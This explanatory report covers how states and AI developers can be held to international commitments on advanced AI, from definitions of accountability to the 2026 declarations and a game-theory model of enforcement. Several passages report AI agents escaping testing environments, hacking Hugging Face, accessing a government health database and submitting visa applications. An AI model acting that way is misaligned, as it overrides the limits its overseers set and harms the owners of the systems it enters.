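# How states and AI developers can be held to international commitments on advanced AI

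## What accountability means when no one can enforce a promise

International commitments on advanced AI are promises that states and companies make across borders about how they will build, test and use the most capable AI systems. A few are treaties. Most are voluntary commitments, public promises that create no legal duty by themselves, and almost none carries an agreed penalty for breaking it. The main companies involved are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each is legally accountable to the governments of the countries where it operates, but its models can affect people nearly everywhere. Enforcement between states is weak because no authority can reliably compel a state to keep a promise or punish it for breaking one.

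Researchers disagree about what could make states and AI developers keep promises that no one can enforce. Some want penalties. Others put more faith in outside inspection, review by peers, a duty to give reasons publicly, citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery, or permanent forums where governments meet with companies and civil society groups. Nearly all of them use the word "accountability", but they often mean different things by it.

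### A definition in four elements

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wrote in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in political talk. He proposed using it more narrowly, for a relationship in which one party is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, another can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences. Bovens calls the first party the actor and the second the forum, though account-giver and account-holder are plainer names.

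An account-holder needs a standard to judge conduct. Bovens does not list one separately, but Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, begin with the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. They add that there must be general recognition that the standard is legitimate and that the account-holder has the authority to apply it, a condition that causes much of the trouble between states.

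Next, the account-giver has to report what it did, how it did it and what resulted. The account-holder can question whether the report is adequate and whether the conduct was right, and the account-giver has to defend both. The account-holder then reaches a verdict, which may well be favourable.

Finally, the verdict may have consequences. Scholars have argued over whether this element belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates answering for one's conduct from merely talking about it. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because some forms of accountability work without formal punishment. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, often have no power to punish and still obtain redress. A national audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on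 the minister. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption, lost her public reputation and career largely through the bad publicity of the process. Grant and Keohane keep the word "sanctions" but count damage to reputation as one, so the two definitions are closer than they look. If only fines and force counted, states and developers could be held accountable for hardly any of their promises about AI.

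Suppose five households share a well, and each promises the others not to use weedkiller within thirty metres of it. They have no landlord and no written contract. The thirty-metre limit is a much better standard than "look after the water", which each household could interpret to suit itself. Information is harder to get because hedges hide the gardens, but a household can let the others in to look, or the five can pay for a water test. When the test finds traces of weedkiller, the neighbours ask who used it. One household explains that knotweed was coming up through its foundations and digging had failed twice. The others ask why it didn't tell them beforehand, and accept the excuse only in part. They cannot fine anyone, but they can demand a second test at that household's expense, stop lending it tools, or reconsider sharing the cost of a new pump. If they are unwilling to do any of these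 things, the household faces nothing worse than an awkward conversation.

Much of what is called accountability falls short of this. A company that publishes a safety report supplies information, but Bovens does not count transparency alone as accountability, because no particular body has to read the report, question its authors or draw a conclusion. Consultation before a decision does not count either, because there is no conduct yet to justify. Grant and Keohane also exclude unilateral force, because a state that attacks another to stop it from doing something constrains it without an accepted standard or a recognised right to judge.

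In practice, too, some elements of accountability can be present without the others. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, points out that detailed reporting may come with little debate and no threat of sanctions. A parliament with full formal powers can be ineffective if its members lack the will or expertise to use them. Journalists can end a politician's career without having any formal powers.

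### Who answers to whom

In the familiar case, the account-holder has authority over the account-giver. A civil servant answers to a minister, and the minister to parliament. Bovens calls this vertical accountability and contrasts it with horizontal accountability, where there is no hierarchy and the obligation is usually moral or self-imposed. Mutual accountability, in which bodies on an equal footing answer to each other, is horizontal. The five households practise it, and states must too if they are to answer to one another at all.

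Companies fall between voluntary and compulsory accountability. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, describe "quasi-voluntary" accountability, in which organisations tighten their own rules and reporting to head off looming regulation. These organisations are formally free to stop, but they have no real choice while the threat of regulation lasts.

Who has the right to act as account-holder is a separate dispute. Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation model, in which the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, from a participation model, in which they answer to those whom their actions affect. In a national election these are roughly the same people, since voters both grant power and live with the results, but across borders the two groups differ. Officials of the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, can say that they answer to the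 governments that set up and fund the Bank, and that the campaign groups criticising them answer to nobody. The campaigners reply that the Bank does not answer to the poor people who live with its projects. Each side is right under its own model, so the argument never seems to be resolved.

Neither model fits a frontier developer or a great power very well. Grant and Keohane note that states and companies did not receive their power from any body remotely representative of the world's population. Shareholders do delegate power to managers, but they have little reason to object when a company gains at outsiders' expense. The participation model, by contrast, includes too many people. If being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at meetings of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, and with AI nearly everyone might have a claim. Within a country, citizenship determines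 who is entitled to a say, but Grant and Keohane find no global public that could settle this between countries. The lack of such a public also supports the objection that accountability needs a shared civic culture, meaning common political habits, trust and ideas of citizenship.

### Seven mechanisms, and whom they reach

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics, even without a global public. These mechanisms vary widely in their power to affect a state or a company.

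- Hierarchical accountability runs from superior to subordinate inside one organisation, so it reaches an official or an employee but neither a state nor a company as a whole.
- Supervisory accountability, in which one organisation oversees another, reaches a company through the state that chartered it, and reaches a state only when that state is weak enough to accept supervision in return for help.
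- Fiscal accountability works through the threat to withhold funds, which can move a government that lives on foreign aid or a company that depends on public money, and hardly anyone else.
- Legal accountability reaches a company in the courts of any country with jurisdiction over it, but reaches a state only where that state has accepted an international court or tribunal, and powerful states often resist.
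- Market accountability gives investors and consumers a hold on companies, and on governments that need to borrow from foreign lenders.
- Peer accountability, in which counterparts evaluate one another and cooperate less with those they rate badly, can reach both states and companies.
- Public reputational accountability also reaches both, through lost prestige and trust, though it bites harder on a company with a well-known brand than on one that few people have heard of.

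Of these mechanisms, Grant and Keohane think only peer and reputational pressure consistently apply to a powerful state from outside. Companies face supervisors and courts at home, and market and reputational pressure abroad. In the late 1990s activists attacked the sportswear company Nike over conditions in its contractors' factories. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but it had a brand to protect. A developer with a popular consumer product is exposed in the same way, while one that sells mainly to governments or other businesses is probably less so. In *Complex accountability and power in global governance*, Keohane (2008) applied the seven mechanisms to multinational companies and concluded that these companies need institutional links with advocacy groups and other firms so that they hear demands in time to respond.

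### Why enforcement between states is weak

Grant and Keohane identify sanctions as the weak component of accountability in world politics. No central government exists to impose them, so other parties must, and only powerful ones can. Although the great powers had been acting through the Security Council to hold Iraq to account, it stopped cooperating with United Nations weapons inspectors in 1998 and refused to readmit them after they left that December. The threat of a damaged reputation also does little to constrain a strong, confident state. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq in 2003, but states had no firm consensus on what counted as legitimate, the United States had ample resources of its own, and foreign criticism did not turn its public against its leaders.

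Trade is the main exception. Members of the World Trade Organization have submitted to rulings on their trade policies, and an injured member can answer a breach with its own trade measures. Grant and Keohane think such decentralised sanctions can work where parties have strong incentives to impose them and the capacity to do so is spread fairly widely, as it is among states of roughly equal power. They also stress a softer restraint, which they do not classify as accountability. States that need one another's cooperation on many matters have to compromise, whether or not anyone judges them.

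A state that breaks a treaty has acted unlawfully, whereas a party that drops a voluntary commitment has only gone back on its word. But a treaty does not by itself ensure that a breach has consequences. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) call law hard when its obligations are binding and precise and a third party, such as a court, has authority over them. Soft law relaxes one or more of these features, and states and firms often prefer it. Because the features can vary separately, a treaty can be quite soft, with loose wording and no court to hear complaints, while a voluntary commitment can name exact tests and dates and let in an outside inspector. A treaty between states also does not normally bind a company directly, so the company's home government must first turn it into domestic law.

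Advanced AI makes most of this harder. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, mostly in the United States and China. So only a few governments can impose sanctions, and they are also the ones that gain most from their own developers' success. Retaliation in kind works poorly too. A state harmed by a trade violation can raise a tariff, but a state that responds to a broken safety promise by dropping its own precautions also endangers itself.

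Secrecy makes it harder to get information about what frontier AI developers are doing. Their training methods, unreleased models and internal test results are commercial secrets, and some may be matters of national security. Grant and Keohane were hopeful only about information, which they thought might be the easiest component of their scheme to achieve. In 2005, that was a fair judgement about development banks and finance ministries.

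The speed of AI development is a problem because accountability works after the fact. It can deter states and developers in advance, but only if they expect the judgement to still matter when it comes. A standard written for one generation of models may also miss what is dangerous about the next. When harm crosses a border, the people who suffer it may have no vote in the country that could have prevented it. Grant and Keohane warn that even democracies favour their own citizens over outsiders, so better accountability at home can leave foreigners worse off.

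### Sanctions and trust

Consequences seem to be the hardest part of accountability to get, but the political theorist Jane Mansbridge disputes that they are the most needed. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008) contrasts two ways of dealing with someone who acts on one's behalf. The sanctions model assumes that the two parties' interests conflict, so it relies on monitoring and punishment. The selection model focuses on first finding an agent who already wants the same things and has a verifiable reputation for honesty and competence, and then relies largely on trust. The agent must still explain their actions, preferably in a two-way conversation that either side can start.

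Part of the case is psychological. In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, Mansbridge (2005) describes an experiment by Edward Deci in which people solved three-dimensional puzzles over three sessions. Only in the second session did one group earn money for each puzzle it completed. In the third, with the experimenter out of the room, that group did fewer puzzles than the people who had not been paid. Mansbridge infers that tight control can likewise weaken the motivation of officials who were already trying to do good work. Solving puzzles differs greatly from working on a company's safety team, but staff who used to report a test result because it worried them might come to report only what the checklist requires.

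Mansbridge has doubts about total openness too. Negotiators need some privacy to show that they understand the other side's position, and they tend to grandstand in public. On this view, it is better to demand the facts and reasons behind a decision, as the United States Supreme Court deliberates in secret but publishes its reasoning.

According to Mansbridge, the selection model is efficient when agents are hard to monitor, face unpredictable decisions and have to act flexibly. Frontier AI development comes close to fitting that description. But the model also requires shared aims and good evidence of them, and rival states and competing companies often lack both. A country also cannot select its neighbours' governments or their AI developers, although it can choose whose models to buy and with whom to share research.

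*Against Accountability* (Mansbridge, 2010) keeps sanctions, but as a periphery around a core of trust, with the size of each depending largely on how corrupt the regime is. That argument concerns citizens and their representatives. Between states and AI developers, the balance would presumably depend on how far their aims already overlap, which will differ from one promise to the next. Their aims overlap a great deal on preventing an accident that would hurt them all, but very little on a restraint that would make one of them lose its lead.

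## What states and AI developers have promised, and who checks

Since 2023, governments and AI developers have issued many statements on the safety of advanced AI. The best known are voluntary commitments by companies and declarations by political leaders, none of which is a treaty. They differ widely in how precisely they specify what signatories will do and in whether outsiders can check compliance.

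### The first promises, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to copy it. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until laws on the same matters came into force. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The White House appointed no body to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

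The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct from its Hiroshima process. The code lists eleven actions for any organisation that develops advanced AI, such as assessing a model's risks throughout its life and reporting on its limits. An organisation can follow the code without signing anything, which made it hard to tell which ones did. In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, opened a voluntary reporting framework, essentially a long questionnaire about how an organisation carries out the code. The OECD publishes the answers so that readers can compare them, but does not audit them.

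The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were stricter on paper. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The signatories were an unusually wide group that included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu AI from China, and companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

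But each company writes its own thresholds. It also decides how much to publish, since it may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It promised to share more detail with trusted parties such as its home government. The companies promised only to explain how, if at all, they involve outsiders in assessing the risks. Researchers have since graded companies on these early promises, and the results were uneven.

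### New Delhi and the Call for Control

Governments met again in New Delhi in February 2026, at a summit that India had organised more around the benefits of AI than its dangers. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration. It deals mainly with access to AI, economic growth and social good. Secure and trustworthy AI is one theme among several, and the initiatives under it are voluntary. The declaration contains no test or date for judging whether a government has kept to it, which probably helps explain why so many governments endorsed it. Developers made separate commitments at the summit to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

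In September the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much narrower text. In the version Stubb published, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. In one such case in July, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI.

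The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluation. They also asked the members of the United Nations, which already runs a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

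The Call is a rather odd commitment because its signatories asked for more than they promised. No company signed it, so testing is "mandatory" only where a government requires it. The request to governments does apply to the signatories themselves, but it has no deadline. Still, the proposed institution is the only idea in any of the 2026 texts for an international body to hold parties to account. As described, it could not impose penalties, but convening states when a threshold is reached would at least give governments an occasion to question one another, which they don't have now.

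Counts of the signatories vary. At the launch on 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. The launch list matches that count, since it includes two Finns and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission, possibly because another country had joined, as the Call was still open for endorsement. The larger gap is the absence of both the United States and China, which The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) pointed out. Britain, Japan, India and France were not on the launch list either, and France's absence made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

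### The American commitment and its deadlines

The United States government preferred to deal with its own companies. On 29 September, after a meeting with President Donald Trump, six of them signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which were both at the White House in 2023, did not sign. The Joint Commitment is a domestic arrangement, but it matters abroad because people all over the world use these companies' models.

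Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Companies are to adopt controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to give the staff in charge enough authority to stop it from hacking into other systems. They are also to submit to third-party assessments and have an independent board committee review internal reports on the controls. Officials announced no way to enforce the plan. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He also doubted that outsiders could easily examine such complex models, and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies.

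A separate reporting channel opened in October, when the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force took its first action because a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The information goes to the American government, and no other government has a role.

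On 3 December the task force and the companies put dates on the September promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

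These are the most exact promises in any of the 2026 texts. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, provided the company discloses it. But as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The company hires the auditor and writes the minimum standards, and none of the listed commitments requires anyone to publish what the auditor finds. How much an auditor can learn will depend on the access it gets inside the company.

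Reporters disagree about whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, would follow a missed one. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), refers to official deadlines under a "nonbinding accord", and Stan says the pledges remain voluntary. "Nonbinding" seems the more accurate description, because a deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot but adds no legal duty.

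### The Paris Declaration

Governments and developers signed the Paris Declaration together on 9 November, at talks convened by President Emmanuel Macron of France, which makes it the closest of these texts to a mutual promise. The version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three parts. The signatories would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They affirmed that everyone involved in AI is responsible and accountable according to their role. They also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning.

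The firmness of each promise depends largely on its verb. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also "commit" to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This second commitment is stronger than it may look because it covers models the public has never seen. But developers promise only to "support" independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could therefore admit no new evaluators and still plausibly claim to have kept its promise.

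The later commitments use weaker verbs. Developers "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, which is easiest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They "recognize" the importance of continuous monitoring and reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

Governments were similarly cautious. They committed to offering secure, confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns without retaliation. On liability, they only recognised a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border harm. One stated purpose of such laws is to give AI companies legal certainty. The liability provision would be the most useful part of the declaration for people injured by a foreign developer's model, if governments acted on it.

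The declaration's passage on incidents is weaker than its heading suggests. The signatories made a general commitment to reporting, but beyond that they only recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. A signatory that has a serious accident therefore has no specific duty to tell the others. The promise on evaluation findings is firmer. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, but they did not settle what counts as sensitive or who decides. The declaration sets no deadline or review date.

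The declaration's signatories promised "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. Those authorities would oversee compliance, with credible third-party evaluation. The promise is therefore as strict as the standards of the country concerned. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in the United States, which did not sign and, in Duball's account, is sticking to self-regulation. Authorities elsewhere, such as those of the European Union, can set conditions for models sold in their own markets, but they could do that without a declaration.

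The French president's version of the declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), mentions verification, in the sense of other parties checking that a promise is being kept, once, in a list of areas where the signatories want quick results. The copy on the Canadian government's website, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), does not contain the word.

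The lists of signatories differ too. The Dutch text names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Canadian text leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society signatories: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. Canada explained that the declaration was still open and the list was changing, so the Dutch text, dated a day later, is more reliable for governments and companies. Attendance is a poor guide to who signed, because around fifty participants joined the talks in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, far more than signed.

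Neither official list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text lacks enforcement power. A more basic problem is that much of the industry made no promise in Paris.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent text is a set of ten principles. King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and several companies agreed to the principles in early December after two months of negotiation. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted them. LaCasse names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta or any Chinese developer.

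The companies agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control, and to respect prudence, fairness, human dignity and the natural environment. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding the principles are and mentions no one responsible for checking them. They would also be hard to check. An auditor can establish whether a company has a shutdown mechanism, but can hardly establish whether it has been prudent until someone works out what prudence requires of a company that trains AI models.

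### Who would ask the questions

The table sets the five texts of 2026 side by side, with signatories as the official lists give them where one exists.

| Text | Who promised what | Who receives the information | Who judges | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration (February) | More than eighty countries: voluntary cooperation on access to AI, growth and trustworthy systems | No specified recipient | No one | Nothing specified |
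| Call for Control (September) | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission: coordinated standards and shared incident reports, plus requests to companies | Evaluators and governments, if companies and states act on the requests | Independent evaluators, and possibly a future international institution | Nothing specified |
| US Joint Commitment (September, deadlines added in December) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI: safety teams, auditors, technical controls and board reviews | The auditor and the board committee | The board committee, with the auditor's help | No announced penalty |
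| Paris Declaration (November) | Nine governments and nine companies: disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms and channels for whistleblowers | The public, for non-sensitive findings; evaluators "where appropriate" | National authorities, with third-party evaluators | Nothing beyond what national law provides |
| Dumfries House Principles (December) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others: ten principles, including human control | No known recipient | No known judge | No known consequence |

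Each text lacks at least one important signatory. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that appear in all three texts that developers signed. Google joined the Joint Commitment and the Dumfries House Principles but not the Paris Declaration, and Meta joined only the Joint Commitment. Only five governments signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. China has endorsed nothing more demanding than the New Delhi declaration, and no Chinese developer is on the official list for Paris, although Zhipu AI had signed in Seoul two years earlier.

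The United States is absent by policy. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, said that countries could talk to one another about AI but must not let the talks "drift toward global governance". The NYU Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. That deal may matter more than some agreements with more signatories, since most frontier developers are in those two countries, but it gives other governments no role in checking compliance.

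On the day of that Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. None of the 2026 texts would have given Australia a right to an explanation. Australia had signed the Call, but OpenAI had not. OpenAI later signed the Joint Commitment, under which its own board committee, its auditor and perhaps the American task force would look into such a case. It then signed the Paris Declaration, but Australia is not on the official lists of signatories. If Australia had signed too, both would have recognised the value of sharing timely information, but OpenAI would still not have been obliged to answer Australia's questions. It might well have cooperated anyway, for the sake of its reputation or because Australian law required it.

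Of the four elements of accountability, the texts most often supply a standard. These standards range from a duty to hire an auditor by a set date to a general commitment to respect human dignity, and companies write many of the detailed ones themselves. The texts also provide for some information, but much of it goes to people the company has chosen, or to the public with the sensitive parts removed.

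Boards judge their own companies and national authorities judge those within their reach, but no signatory can require one in another country to explain itself. Although none of the texts sets consequences for breaking a promise, the lack of anyone entitled to ask questions may do more harm. Damage to reputation can serve as a sanction even if a text doesn't provide for it, as long as somebody credible publicly concludes that a company or government has broken its promise. None of these texts makes anyone responsible for reaching such conclusions.

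## The case that promises need penalties

None of the 2026 texts on advanced AI sets a penalty for breaking it. Some international lawyers would not worry much about that, because states keep most of their agreements anyway. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom break them on purpose. They traced most breaches to vague wording, a shortage of money or skilled staff, and the time it takes to change an economy, so they recommended help and discussion rather than punishment.

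The enforcement school, a rival group of scholars, accepts most of these facts but draws the opposite lesson. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that compliance is generally good and that states have achieved it with little enforcement. But they call the policy conclusions drawn from this record "dangerously contaminated by endogeneity and selection problems".

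### Compliance and depth

The selection problem arises because states decide what goes into a treaty and whether to join it. If they doubt that they can punish cheating, they tend to write a treaty that nobody is much tempted to break. Agreements without penalties then have excellent compliance records, but those records don't show whether states would keep a harder promise. Similarly, patients whom doctors send home without surgery usually recover well, mainly because they were not very ill.

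The enforcement school cares about an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, draws a related distinction between compliance, which is only whether conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, which is how much the rule changes conduct. A demanding rule can therefore achieve more than an easy one, even if fewer states comply with it.

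The six companies in the American Joint Commitment promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. If they all do, compliance will be perfect. But if all six had been planning to hire one anyway, the promise's depth would be zero, because it wouldn't have changed what they did. A promise to stop training a model that is about to overtake every rival would be very deep, and no company has yet had to keep one like it under pressure.

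The argument allows that some agreements need no penalties. States mostly respect each other's radio frequencies because a broadcaster that uses a neighbour's frequency also spoils its own signal. Downs and colleagues are concerned with promises that a party could profit from breaking. The deeper such a promise is, the more a party usually gains by breaking it, and the stronger the punishment has to be.

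### A worked example of slow detection

A simple game makes the claim precise. Two rival developers, or two rival states, have each promised not to train a certain dangerous kind of model. In every round, each side either keeps its promise or secretly breaks it. If both keep their promises, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one breaks its promise, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both break their promises, each gets 1.

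This game is the prisoner's dilemma if it is played once. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both sides therefore cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Repeated play can change that, because each side can threaten to abandon restraint permanently if it catches the other cheating.

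Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 3 next round is worth 2.4 now, and one two rounds away is worth 1.92. A payoff of 3 every round is therefore worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Now suppose that cheating goes unseen for k rounds. The cheat gets 5 in each of them, because the other side is still holding back, and then 1 in every round after that. The first part is worth 5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) and the second δᵏ/(1 − δ). Restraint holds only if keeping the promise is worth at least as much as both parts together. Multiplying everything by (1 − δ) leaves

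3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, and so δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

Payoffs in the round when punishment starts must count at least half as much as payoffs now. If the other side notices a violation after one round, δ must be at least 0.50. The minimum rises to 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) if noticing takes two rounds, and to 0.84 (the fourth root) if it takes four.

A harsher penalty can make up for slow detection. Suppose sanctions lower the cheater's payoff after discovery from 1 to −3. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 8δᵏ, so δᵏ only needs to reach 0.25.

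| Rounds before detection | Minimum δ if the cheat gets 1 afterwards | Minimum δ if the cheat gets −3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

With the harsher penalty, a delay of four rounds is no more dangerous than a delay of two rounds without it.

The same arithmetic applies to a promise's depth. Suppose a stricter promise gives each side 4 per round when both keep it, but gives a cheat 8. If cheating is detected after one round, the minimum δ rises from 0.50 to 0.57. To bring it back to 0.50, the punishment has to leave the cheat with 0 per round instead of 1.

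In an AI race, δ may be low even for a patient government, because it also reflects the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a round lasts three months, and each one brings a one-in-five chance that somebody gets too far ahead for anyone to punish them. Then δ cannot exceed 0.8. At that ceiling, restraint survives a detection delay of three rounds (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) but not one of four rounds, or a full year (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). This calculation leaves out whatever the winner gains, which would make cheating more tempting. A project could plausibly stay hidden for a year, since training methods and unreleased models are already secret.

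The payoffs are assumptions. If each side prefers to hold back when the other does, the game is a stag hunt, and reassurance matters more than punishment. The example also assumes that detection, when it comes, is certain and that nobody raises a false alarm.

### Penalties proposed for AI

Several groups have tried to design an agreement with the penalties that the 2026 texts lack. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and recommended a conditional treaty. Only developers training models above a threshold of computing power would have to pass audits, which would cover the model, their information security and how they run the company. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The penalty is delay, which could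 hurt a company competing to develop AI first more than a fine would.

Computing power appeals to treaty designers because inspectors can count it, usually in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. But the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the main threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and any threshold needs regular revision as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. Safety tests are even less settled. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A developer ordered to pause could therefore plausibly dispute the test result, which would make a breach harder to punish.

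Some proposals use trade as the penalty. In one, by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), an international body would certify countries whose regulation of AI met common standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, or to sell that country specialised chips. A government would then have a commercial reason to regulate its developers, even if it cared little about the risks.

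Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They want to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards such AI as a threat to human survival. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only with its approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that could help people get round these limits.

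States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused could face economic sanctions. The halt has to be global because, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. They concede that the plan would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist.

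The sanctions in this plan are aimed mainly at everyone except its two leaders, China and the United States. If one of them cheated, the obvious penalty would be for the other to resume development, which is the punishment in the repeated game. Fast detection is therefore crucial, so much more of the plan deals with tracking chips than with designing sanctions.

In September 2025, more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, backed a less detailed demand, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line is something that no AI developer may do, or allow a model to do, in any circumstances. The signatories urged governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but left them to choose the mechanisms. With less than four weeks left, none of the 2026 texts comes close to meeting the request.

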